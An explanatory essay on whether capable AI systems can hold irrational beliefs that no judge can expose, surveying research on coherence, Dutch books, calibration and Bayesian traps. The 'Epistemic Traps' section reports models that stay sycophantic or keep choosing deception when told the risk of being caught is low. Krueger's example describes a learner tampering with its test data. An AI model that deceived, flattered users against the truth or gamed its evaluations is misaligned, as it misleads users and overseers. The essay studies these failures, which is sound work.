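# Irrational beliefs in capable AI systems that cannot be shown to be irrational

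## What it means for an AI's belief to be irrational, and to be shown to be

An AI system's belief is irrational if it conflicts with the system's other beliefs or if the system's evidence does not support it. AI systems acquire most of what they treat as true during training, when developers adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) to fit large amounts of text and, later, human ratings. Some of the resulting beliefs rest on good evidence, but others may rest on accidents of the text or on answers that raters happened to like, and a capable system can express both kinds equally fluently. The philosophy of knowledge, probability theory, and experiments on language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) all bear on whether a system could hold irrational beliefs that no one can show to be irrational.

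Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, posed a version of the problem in 2009. He began with anosognosia, a condition in which brain damage removes both an ability and the awareness of having lost it. Some stroke patients, for example, deny that their left arm is paralyzed. When a doctor pointed out to one woman that her arm had not moved, she said it was her daughter's. Yudkowsky asked readers to suppose that all humans have a similar fault about some plain fact, with no healthy doctor to notice it. He then imagined an AI whose designers can find no such fault in it. Its subsystems have different designs and catch one another's errors, it has an explicit goal of telling the truth, and its owner knows of exactly two errors among a couple of hundred claims it made with 99% confidence. This AI now reports, with 99.9% confidence, something its owner finds insane,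 and adds that human brains have a built-in tendency to deny it. Yudkowsky asked how strange the claim could be before the owner stopped thinking that the AI was the sane one.

The case is hard because the AI's claim will seem absurd to the owner whether the fault is in the AI or in the owner, so the owner's disbelief is little evidence of which one is wrong. A faulty AI would have no better way to tell, since it might inspect itself, find nothing and honestly report that. The first question is whether an AI can hold an irrational belief that its judge (the person or simpler system that must decide whether its conclusion is sound) cannot expose. The second is whether the judge can tell that situation from one in which the fault is the judge's own.

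### How people ascribe beliefs to an AI

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) say that a system believes a claim, roughly, when it tends to reason and act in ways that make sense if the claim is true. They add that readers who object to the word "belief" can substitute "belief-like states" and lose little. The definition does not require consciousness.

The most direct evidence of what a system believes is its answers. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and in *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to calculate strength of belief from those probabilities. They suggest asking the model whether a claim is true, then dividing the total probability of assenting answers by the total probability of assenting and dissenting answers combined. If 60% of the probability goes to "yes" and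 its equivalents, 20% to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions, the model's degree of belief is 60/80, or 75%. The method captures only the belief a model reveals in its answers, and they acknowledge that it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

A belief should also show up in choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would score higher. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, the degree of belief, had to account for all the responses.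 For highly capable models, the number inferred from some responses ordered the others correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, one plain request for a probability captured more than 90% of this predictive power. Asking a strong model what it believes is therefore a fair way to measure its beliefs, at least on single yes-or-no questions.

Asking an AI why it believes something is less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four fairly small models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages, each with four graded attributes such as safety or efficacy. A simple formula fitted to the models' earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the models named the same decisive attribute as the formula only 61% of the time. The formula is itself inferred from the choices, so some of the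 mismatch may be due to errors in the formula. The result still matters here because whether a belief is irrational often depends on the reasons for it.

Researchers can also look inside the system for a pattern of activity that behaves as a belief should. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions that philosophers have set for internal representation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives four tests for calling such a representation a belief: it should be accurate where one would expect the system to be right, cohere with the system's other representations, occur across different subjects, and help produce the output. Accuracy and coherence are also marks of rationality, so a system that failed those two tests everywhere would have no beliefs by this standard. Irrational beliefs can therefore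 only be exceptions in a system that is mostly accurate and coherent, where they would be hardest to notice.

### Four cases to keep apart

A false belief need not be irrational. If a clerk enters the wrong blood type in a patient's hospital record, an AI that reads the record will form a false belief that its evidence supports.

An irrational belief lacks the support of good evidence. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, a survey of the philosophical literature, describes Jack, who believes that NASA and the world's governments are hiding the fact that the Earth is flat. He got this belief from friends who know no science, and he keeps it despite overwhelming evidence against it.

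True beliefs can have the same defect. In another of Sullivan-Bissett's examples, Katie believes that her wife is faithful because she dwells on occasional expressions of love and disregards the late nights and the phone calls in the small hours. Even if her wife is faithful, against the odds, Katie's reasons for believing it are still poor. Anyone who scored her answer against the facts would mark it correct, which makes true beliefs held for bad reasons hard to test for.

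Finally, a system may produce a statement that it does not believe. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of well-established facts. Several models at first rejected the claim that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, but accepted it after the researchers got them to agree that user and model were friends and that friendship requires trust. That argument gives no evidence about Spain's capital. The models' later statements probably did not express what they treat as true, but the transcript does not rule out that their belief changed for the length of the conversation. It is similarly unclear whether a model believes the falsehoods that researchers deliberately train into it, known as planted beliefs, or merely repeats them.

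### Coherence, evidence and calibration

Coherence is the easiest standard to check, because checking it requires no knowledge of the world. For example, a system might give a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%. If the system will buy a ticket that pays one unit when an event occurs at a price equal to its probability for that event, a bettor can sell it a ticket on rain for 0.60 and a ticket on no rain for 0.50, collecting 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor keeps 0.10 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each fair by the system's own probabilities but together guaranteeing it a loss, is called a Dutch book.

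*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) caps the total stakes at one unit, since otherwise the bettor could multiply the gain without limit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) explains that, with this cap, the profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Here that forecast is 55% and 45%, five points away from each of the original figures. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

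Real models do make such errors. In one forecast that Andrews and Sarkar reproduce, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two adjoining ranges of a share's return, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. But passing a coherence check is very little evidence that a forecast is accurate. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

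To catch that forecaster, one has to compare beliefs with evidence. On the usual account, which Sullivan-Bissett sets out, a rational belief arises in response to sufficient evidence and stays sensitive to evidence against it. To apply this standard, a judge needs to know what the belief is about and what evidence the believer had. Neither is needed to spot a contradiction, because someone who believes both a claim and its negation has gone wrong whatever the claim is.

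A system is calibrated if the things to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single belief, and a system can be calibrated while ignoring evidence. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a system that gives a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated.

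### Whether these standards apply to language models at all

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models are arational, meaning that, as with a toaster, no norm of reasoning applies to them. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone can imagine being the head chef of a French restaurant without error even though she isn't one. A model that has had no training beyond predicting text may have built up an internal picture of the world, but that picture only has to help with prediction, whether or not it is true. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, and that there is no reason to demand coherence from it, since the text it learned from is full of contradictions.

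Further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for. Training on text that developers select for its truth might do the same, as might connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera. The philosopher James Joyce argued that probabilities that aim at truth should be coherent. Suppose we score a forecast by adding up the squared distances between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what does not), so that lower is better. The forecast of 60% for rain and 50% for no rain scores 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it does not. The coherent forecast of 55% and 45% does better in both cases, scoring 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens.

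The weakest link is between ratings and truth, because, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters reward what they themselves believe to be true. They also note that a model that contradicts itself may have failed as a reasoner or may have succeeded in learning inconsistent text, and that telling which would require a new model whose training text has a known degree of inconsistency. They do not apply norms for revising beliefs in light of evidence, because they find it unclear what counts as evidence for a language model.

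Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, go further and argue that if language models think at all, they only associate. They identify an association by what can change it. If someone believes that fish made him sick, explaining that the cause was poison will not stop the smell of fish from making him nauseous. Only repeated exposure will, or a new association of the opposite kind. They hold that models change only in these ways. More training on text weakens a link between words by showing one without the other, and training on human ratings attaches a reward or a penalty to the link. Conversation is an apparent counterexample, since a model's answer can change when a user supplies a reason. They reply that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which a conversation does not change. They conclude that what the user types never becomes a belief, and so cannot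 be the model's reason for anything.

Much depends on that premise about weights, and Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence against it. They had a model reason about a case several times, then asked it repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which stretch came before, and answers that followed the same stretch generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different stretches. If a belief is whatever steers a system's reasoning and choices, some of a model's beliefs are in the text in front of it. Gottlieb and colleagues could still say that this kind of steering does not involve reasons.

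Other philosophers are more sceptical. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that a language model does not think, because a thinker must be largely rational and a language model would not be. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that the outputs have literal meaning, because models lack the necessary intentions, but it accepts that people can gain knowledge from the outputs. That is enough for practical purposes, since a person who acts on an AI's conclusion needs to know whether the evidence supports it, whatever we call the state that produced it.

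### Three ways of escaping proof

A belief's irrationality may be unprovable in principle, which means that no test of the available data could expose it. Andrews makes this point about a system's answers. Once they meet every condition of a representation theorem, no further test of the same answers can show that the system is irrational in that theorem's sense, even if its prior (the probability it gave a claim before considering the evidence) was terrible. Similarly, the forecaster who is certain of the 150% rise cannot be shown to be irrational until the market opens. New data can expose an irrational belief, so whether its irrationality is provable depends on the data the judge has.

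A belief's irrationality may instead be unprovable in practice, when a test exists but takes too long. For example, several hundred of a system's statements may be inconsistent only when taken together, and nobody knows a method that finds such contradictions quickly in every case.

A belief may also be impossible to prove irrational because people disagree about what counts as rational. Some philosophers compare a believer with an ideal reasoner that has unlimited computing power, others with what a reasoner with limited means could manage. Suppose a system assigns a 40% probability to a difficult theorem that follows from axioms it fully accepts. It is irrational by the first standard but may not be by the second.

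## Arguments about whether training produces a mix of sound and unsound beliefs

Irrational beliefs that cannot be shown to be irrational are a problem only if capable systems have them. Some writers expect that such systems won't, because a system that is good at improving itself should find and remove its own irrationality. Others expect training to produce a mix of sound and unsound beliefs.

### The case that capable systems become rational

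In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems will try to improve themselves and that people probably can't prevent this. He expected a self-improving system to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The system would then try to act roughly like a rational agent in economics, choosing the action with the best expected result.

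The usual argument that highly capable systems will be coherent is that incoherent ones can be exploited. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* sets out this argument but rejects its conclusion. The argument says that an agent without coherent preferences will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that does worse than another available plan however things turn out. A superintelligent agent is unlikely to do that, so its preferences will be coherent, or nearly so. The equivalent argument for beliefs uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. A system has a reason to make its probabilities coherent so that it doesn't accept such bets.

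The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first step in 2023. An agent may have no preference between two options even after one of them improves slightly. For example, someone torn between law and music may stay torn after the law firm adds a hundred dollars to its offer. Thornley argued that such an agent can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing any utility function. The threat of a Dutch book also gives a system no reason to correct a prior that is terrible but coherent.

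In *Let's Talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger named the broader idea that systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, and he doubted it. His counterexample was a supervised learner, a program that learns from labelled examples. Suppose one learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs and is scored on its accuracy on a separate set of test photographs. Some are too blurred for anyone to classify, so better predictions alone will never achieve a perfect score. But replacing the test set with pictures of dogs would make the answer "dog" always right, so a system that reasoned about how to maximize its accuracy would tamper with the test data. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learners don't do this even when they have the opportunity. A strong version of the thesis predicts that they would start to, given enough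 capacity and training pressure.

Krueger suspected that self-improvement has a ceiling. A system might never rise above a certain level of rationality unless it started above it, just as repeatedly adding 1 never reaches infinity. His main argument was that rationality is largely a design choice, because developers can build a system that looks only one step ahead or has a flawed model of the world written into it. But he broadly agreed that the simplest solution to a complex enough task is often a goal-directed process inside the model.

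The cat-and-dog learner fails to choose a clever action, which is different from holding a bad belief. A comment on Krueger's post describes a case of bad belief in an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers made it certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. No evidence can correct this, because an agent that revises its beliefs by the laws of probability can never move away from a probability of 1. The commenter argued that the fault would disappear if the agent built a successor. The agent would have no reason to write the belief in, because it would expect any intelligent system to discover for itself that 51 is prime, and the successor would then discover that it isn't. But a successor that learned from the older agent's answers, instead of working things out independently, could inherit the mistake.

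### Imitated rationality

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a language model's rationality is incidental and therefore brittle. In the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict text that people wrote. If it learns chess this way, it gets the same reward for guessing the next move whether the player it is copying won or lost. When it corrects a mistake that a user points out, it does so because corrections usually follow such remarks in human writing. The post warns that the model may stop imitating rational people and start imitating something else. Its main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which wrote angry replies to a user.

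Some commenters objected that this describes only models trained purely on prediction. Systems that learn mainly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) would be different, though the post's author thought them unlikely to lead to human-level AI soon. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, seemed able to reason without writing out the steps. Texts often give the result of a calculation without the working, so a model that predicts the result must do the calculation by some method, which need not resemble anything in the text. It would therefore not be imitating human reasoning. Others said that perfect rationality is impossible to compute and that rationality comes in degrees. The author replied that irrational failures become rarer as models improve, but that nothing guarantees they will disappear before models reach human-level ability.

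The part about rewards is out of date. Developers now follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and only correct ones earn the reward. This favors correct answers in subjects where they can be checked. Elsewhere, training still depends on imitation and the approval of human raters. If the argument is sound, we should expect a mix of sound and unsound beliefs, with the unsound ones concentrated in subjects where answers are hard to check.

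The post also says that models will probably be biased toward doing things the way humans do. This bias matters more for detection than the angry chatbot does. If most human writers share a mistake, a model that learned from them probably shares it too, and a human judge will see nothing wrong.

### Goldstein's theorem

Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the way language models produce answers makes some incoherence unavoidable. Suppose A and B are two horses in a race with other runners. When asked whether A will win, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6, and it gives the same probabilities for B. When asked whether A or B will win, it correctly gives "yes" 0.8, since only one of them can win. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer that A won't win, that B won't win, and that one of them will.

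Some philosophers think that a rational person may do this too, because an assertion is only a best guess. Goldstein therefore extends the example to stated probabilities. Let the model be unsure which of three hypotheses gives the horses' true chances:

| | Weight the model gives it | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
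| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answer for each horse alone comes from hypothesis 1, which gives 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% and are together more probable than hypothesis 1, so the model answers 30%. The answer should be 70%, the sum of the other two. If the model trades bets that pay $100 at these prices, it pays $30 for a bet on A and $40 for a bet on B, and it sells a bet on "A or B" for $30. This leaves it $40 down. If either horse wins, it collects $100 and owes $100, and if neither wins, no money changes hands, so it loses $40 in every case. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and give 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

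Goldstein makes the same argument about choices. A model that spreads its probability over several rankings of three options can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small amount for each swap around this cycle. If the model picks its answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it is even less coherent, because it will sometimes contradict its earlier answer to the same question.

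The theorem assumes, first, that the model's probabilities for words respect meaning, so that it is as likely to answer "yes" to a question as "no" to the opposite question. Goldstein thinks an ideally rational model must satisfy this. Some models fail it badly. After learning that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, they cannot answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" The second assumption is that the model is uncertain about likelihoods. In the general version of the example, this means that no single hypothesis has half the weight. Goldstein argues that human writing about likelihoods varies, so a good predictor of text will spread its probability over several hypotheses, and that training usually penalizes extreme predictions.

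In a footnote, he sets aside the training that comes after the prediction stage as irrelevant. That is fair as a point about the mechanism, because a model with further training still chooses words by their probabilities. But the second assumption is about how spread out those probabilities are, and later training can change that. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also work out the weighted average first, and will then almost certainly answer 21%. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could justify a contradiction. The most advanced models rarely contradicted themselves, while models that had received extra training on a narrow task often did. Random sampling should have produced contradictions wherever a model was uncertain, so the advanced models were probably not very uncertain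 about these questions. Forecasts are harder, and *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of probability judgments, found about a 4.5-fold difference in coherence across seven leading models. A gap that large suggests that the size of the problem depends on a model's training, even if the way models produce text makes the problem possible.

Goldstein considers the reply that a model could be coherent within one conversation. A capable model that can see it has already said 30% for A and 40% for B will say 70% for the pair. He accepts this, and suggests that the believer may then be the conversation rather than the underlying model. However, this makes matters worse for a judge, because it removes the contradiction that was the only sign of a problem. The answers 30%, 40% and 70% are coherent, but they come from a hypothesis to which the model gives a weight of only 0.4, and its overall estimate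 for the pair was 46%.

Another reply is that the model's internal states may be coherent even when its answers are not. If we measure belief by the method of Hofweber and colleagues, the model in the first horse-race example believes that A will win to degree 0.4, B to degree 0.4 and the pair to degree 0.8, which is coherent. Goldstein answers that these numbers don't function as beliefs, because a person's beliefs combine with desires to produce an action, whereas a model produces words according to how likely they are. Smolin and Wilder's results count against this answer, because they link the probabilities that capable models state to the decisions they make.

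### False beliefs that experience never contradicts

A system can also reason well and still end up with a false belief because it starts from a wrong model of the world. The economics paper *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), by Esponda and Pouzo, studies players who can consider only a limited set of models of their situation, none of which may be right. Each player acts, sees what follows, adopts the available model that best fits what it saw, and then chooses the best action according to that model. If the player was already taking that action, it has no reason to change and is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the players' behavior settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

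Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, applied the theory to AI. In one of their examples, a chatbot must either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and then sees whether its answer wins approval. The chatbot assumes that the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to 100%, so it cannot represent people who usually like both.

Suppose that people in fact approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections, so honesty is the better policy. A chatbot that always agrees gets 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. Its prediction of 60% matches everything it observes, and because it never corrects anyone, it never gets evidence that 40% is wrong. A chatbot that always corrects people gets 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting them. The chatbot's final behavior therefore depends on how often it agrees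 at the start. With these numbers, Xu and colleagues' formula puts the tipping point at agreeing 75% of the time.

A learner with an adequate model would become honest whenever correction won approval more often than agreement did. With the faulty model, honesty is the only stable outcome if correction wins approval more than half the time and agreement less than half. If both win approval less than half the time, the system never settles, because its current behavior always looks worse than the alternative. The same mathematics applies to a system that confuses fluency with truth.

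Their other model concerns deception. The system can take an honest action worth 10 points or a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The system can assign only a limited range of probabilities to being caught. If that range stops at 10%, it will go on deceiving even if it gets caught every time. If the range starts at 90%, it will always be honest. Its estimate of the risk might then be far off, but it will never get the evidence to show this because it never deceives.

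Xu and colleagues tested both theoretical models on six families of language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the first experiment, they tried 100 combinations of the two approval rates. They ran each combination 10 times, with 50 rounds per run, and the language model could see its last 10 results. The language models were reliably honest where the theory predicted it. Where both rates were high, behavior varied a lot, and some runs got stuck in agreement. Where both were low, the language models switched back and forth most often. In the second experiment, system prompts (standing instructions) gave each language model one of the ranges of belief. Those with the overconfident prompt chose deception nearly every time, even as the chance of being caught approached 100%, while those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when that chance was zero.

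The mathematics is sound, but the experiments are weaker evidence than they look. In the first, a simple habit of repeating whatever was just rewarded and switching after a failure would produce much of the same pattern. In the second, the researchers wrote the faulty belief into the instructions, so a model that ignored its failures may have been following those instructions. In both, the models learned within a conversation while their weights stayed fixed, so neither experiment shows that training leads real systems into such traps. Showing that would require a system that seldom tried the alternative during training.

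### Whether smarter systems are less coherent

The arguments for a mix would weaken as systems improved if greater intelligence made them more coherent. In a 2023 blog post, *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He had volunteers list 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five volunteers ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behavior fitted the pursuit of a single consistent goal. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter were also ranked as less coherent.

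Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and listed its problems. The raters agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. People may also see incoherence in any behavior they don't understand. For example, a crow may be as consistent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of its behavior.

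Three years later, he and others replaced the opinions with measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided a model's error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They define incoherence as variance's share of the total error, so a model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and one whose errors are pure scatter scores 1. This measure has little to do with coherence in the sense of obeying the laws of probability, since a forecaster who gave the same contradictory probabilities every time would have no variance.

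The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, and the tasks included science questions, general knowledge and programming. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that came from scatter. When the researchers split the answers to a single question at the median length of reasoning, the answers with longer reasoning were more scattered but about equally accurate. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent ones on the hardest. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number, so the average of 32 answers had about a thirty-second of the variance of a single answer, but it left bias unchanged.

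Critics of the "Hot Mess" paper, part of a research program at the AI company Anthropic, objected mainly to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) argues that the study switches between its technical definition of the word and the ordinary one. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that at least three mechanisms, each needing a different fix, contribute to the single number. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* goes further and argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results.

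These objections matter less for irrational beliefs, where the important part of the error is bias. Anyone can expose scatter by asking the same question again, but that won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors were repeatable.

### Which of these beliefs a judge could find

Most of the arguments for a mix predict that AI systems will have irrational beliefs, but not that those beliefs will be hard to find. The contradictions Goldstein describes appear as soon as someone asks an AI related questions in separate conversations, and he suggests that people could use them to drain a rogue AI's resources. Anyone can also find the error of the overconfident deceiver in *Epistemic Traps* by comparing its belief about the risk of getting caught with how often it gets caught.

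Two of the arguments predict beliefs that could escape notice. A system that always agrees with its users never produces the evidence against its view of honesty, so a judge who has only its record can't find the error. Someone who can make the system disagree with users still could. A mistake that a model copied from nearly everyone who wrote on a subject is harder to detect, because the judge probably makes it too. Neither argument shows how common such beliefs are. But if Omohundro was right that systems will remove their own contradictions, such beliefs will make up a growing share of the irrationality that remains.

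## What a system's answers alone can show

The easiest way to look for irrational beliefs is to ask a system many related questions and compare its answers with one another. Several proofs show how much this can reveal.

### A complete test of coherence

Andrews builds his tests of AI systems on representation theorems. A representation theorem lists rules for behavior and proves that a system obeys them if and only if some objective, such as a set of probabilities or a utility function, accounts for everything it did. In de Finetti's theorem, for example, the rule is that no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities, and the objective is a set of probabilities for every way things could turn out.

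Suppose again that a system gives rain a 60% probability and no rain 50%. A bettor stakes *r* on rain and *n* on no rain. A negative stake means selling a ticket, and the sizes of the two stakes may add up to at most one unit. If it rains, the bettor makes 0.4*r* − 0.5*n*. If it stays dry, the bettor makes 0.5*n* − 0.6*r*. The best stakes make the smaller of these two profits as large as possible. Finding them is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software can solve. Here the bettor should sell half a unit of each ticket, which earns 0.05 whether or not it rains.

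The bettor can't guarantee more than 0.05 per unit of stakes, because the coherent forecast of 55% and 45% is only five points from each of the system's figures. If that forecast were right, one unit of stakes would earn at most 0.05 on average, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average. The same reasoning proves half of de Finetti's theorem. If a system's own probabilities are coherent, every bet at those prices earns nothing on average under those probabilities, so no bet can earn a profit in all cases. The other half is that a system is coherent whenever no Dutch book against it exists, so the linear program tests every rule of coherence at once. Most consistency checks cover only a few rules, such as the rule that a claim and its negation sum to 1, and a system that passes them may still break another. Andrews therefore argues that if a system passes the linear program,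 further tests of the same answers can't show it to be irrational.

The judge can still ask new questions. Suppose a system gives 55% to rain and 45% to no rain, which passes. If it then gives 60% to "rain and strong wind", it fails, because rain with wind can't be more likely than rain. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to the list can raise the incoherence the program finds but never lower it.

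Comparing answers also assumes that they all come from one believer. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a case where this is doubtful. Suppose half the people who wrote a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and each camp tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts text perfectly might then give the claim 70% when a user asks in one style and 30% when a user asks in the other. Someone who buys a bet on the claim at 0.30 and sells it at 0.70 keeps 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. The model has made no mistake about the text, since style is good evidence of which camp is writing. Dragonevskiy still counts this as a defect in a system that answers questions, because users choose their wording freely and it carries no information about the claim. Andrews also counts contradictions between different wordings of a question, but he would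 assign the system one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because he doubts that answers given in different roles have to agree.

Andrews applies the same method to choices. Suppose a system pays 10 for two apples and four loaves when four apples and two loaves would have cost 8. The prices of apples and loaves then swap, and it pays 10 for the second basket when the first would have cost 8. These choices form a circle, because the system bought each basket when the other was cheaper, and no buyer who prefers more to less would make both. The economist Afriat proved that choices without such circles always fit some utility function. A theorem by Echenique and Saito covers investments with uncertain results. If the choices pass its test, some prior and some utility function together account for them.

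A system can pass in all of these cases and still have a terrible prior, and training it to pass may even produce one. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a program that searched for Dutch books. In his first attempt, half of the runs ended with uninformative answers, which he fixed by adding a term that rewarded calibration. But he found that a larger, 7-billion-parameter model had almost no incoherence and was nearly certain about most questions, and he attributes part of its coherence to that confidence.

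### A belief that no observation can change

Suppose an AI that oversees a company's accounts gives a 95% probability to the claim that a rival has a spy in the company, one so skilled that everything looks exactly as it would without him. An audit then finds nothing. The system expected a clean audit with 99% probability if there was a spy, and with 99% probability if there wasn't. Bayes' rule, the law for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how strongly that possibility predicted the result:

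- spy: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405
- no spy: 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495

The total is 0.99, and the spy's share is 0.9405/0.99, or 95%. If the audit had raised a false alarm, the two numbers would have been 0.0095 and 0.0005, and the spy's share would still have been 95%. Because every observation is equally likely with and without the spy, the system's belief will stay at 95% forever.

The system is coherent and responds to evidence as Bayes' rule requires. A second system with the same expectations and a prior of 5% will stay at 5%. The two systems make identical predictions about every audit, so no result will favor one over the other.

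The judge can ask the system how likely a clean audit is if there is a spy and if there isn't. The system gives the same answer to both questions, which shows that nothing it has seen supports its belief and that the whole 95% comes from its prior. In what *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) calls the subjective tradition, this is no objection, because almost any coherent prior is acceptable. *Coherence, charity and triangulation* holds that beliefs must also be connected to a world that people share, and that statisticians can make this connection by basing priors on the frequencies of related cases. If one comparable company in 200 has had a spy, a prior of 95% looks absurd. But that count includes only spies whom someone caught, and the system's claim is about a spy whom nobody can catch.

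A system could also hide the problem in how it weighs the evidence. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that there was a spy, and holds that an accountant's nervous laugh was 361 times as likely if there was one. That raises the odds of a spy from 1:19 to 19:1, or 95%. Most people would find 361 ridiculous, but it breaks no law of probability.

In *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*, Pavlovic and Pavlovic study a related possibility in systems that keep revising their theories. They treat a theory as a program that predicts both the next observation and its own next revision. A program can work on its own description, and Gödel used the same kind of self-reference to prove that arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Pavlovic and Pavlovic use self-reference to construct, for any process, an explanation that stays consistent with all of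 its own later revisions. They call such a theory testable but unfalsifiable. However, this explanation predicts everything the process visibly does, so, as with the spy, it can be false only about things that nobody observes.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic also construct beliefs that bring about their own confirmation. For example, a social network might tell its first users that more than half of their friends have already joined, which persuades people to join until the claim is true. A judge who checks the claim later will find nothing wrong. They suggest that chatbots may arrive at such beliefs, but they prove only that such beliefs are possible, and they acknowledge having tried the constructions only on toy examples.

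### Whether evidence allows more than one rational opinion

Whether the system that believes in the spy is irrational depends partly on whether a body of evidence can allow more than one rational opinion about a claim. Philosophers who accept uniqueness think it never can, and those who accept permissivism think it sometimes can.

*Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, by Jackson and LaFore, describes the philosopher Roger White's objection to permissivism. White argued that if the same evidence made it rational to believe a claim and also rational to disbelieve it, then which opinion someone ended up with would depend on something unrelated to the truth. People could also switch between the two opinions whenever they liked.

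Permissivists reply that evidence supports a claim only relative to a person's standards. People may differ in how they weigh believing truths against avoiding errors, or in how much they value simplicity. Jackson and LaFore's example is the dinosaur *Stegosaurus*. Some paleobiologists think the plates and spikes along its back regulated its temperature, others that they were for defense, and others that they helped the animals recognize one another. They all have the same fossils, and none seems irrational. Jackson and LaFore conclude that evidence alone sometimes doesn't settle what to believe, but they allow that evidence and a person's standards together might always settle it.

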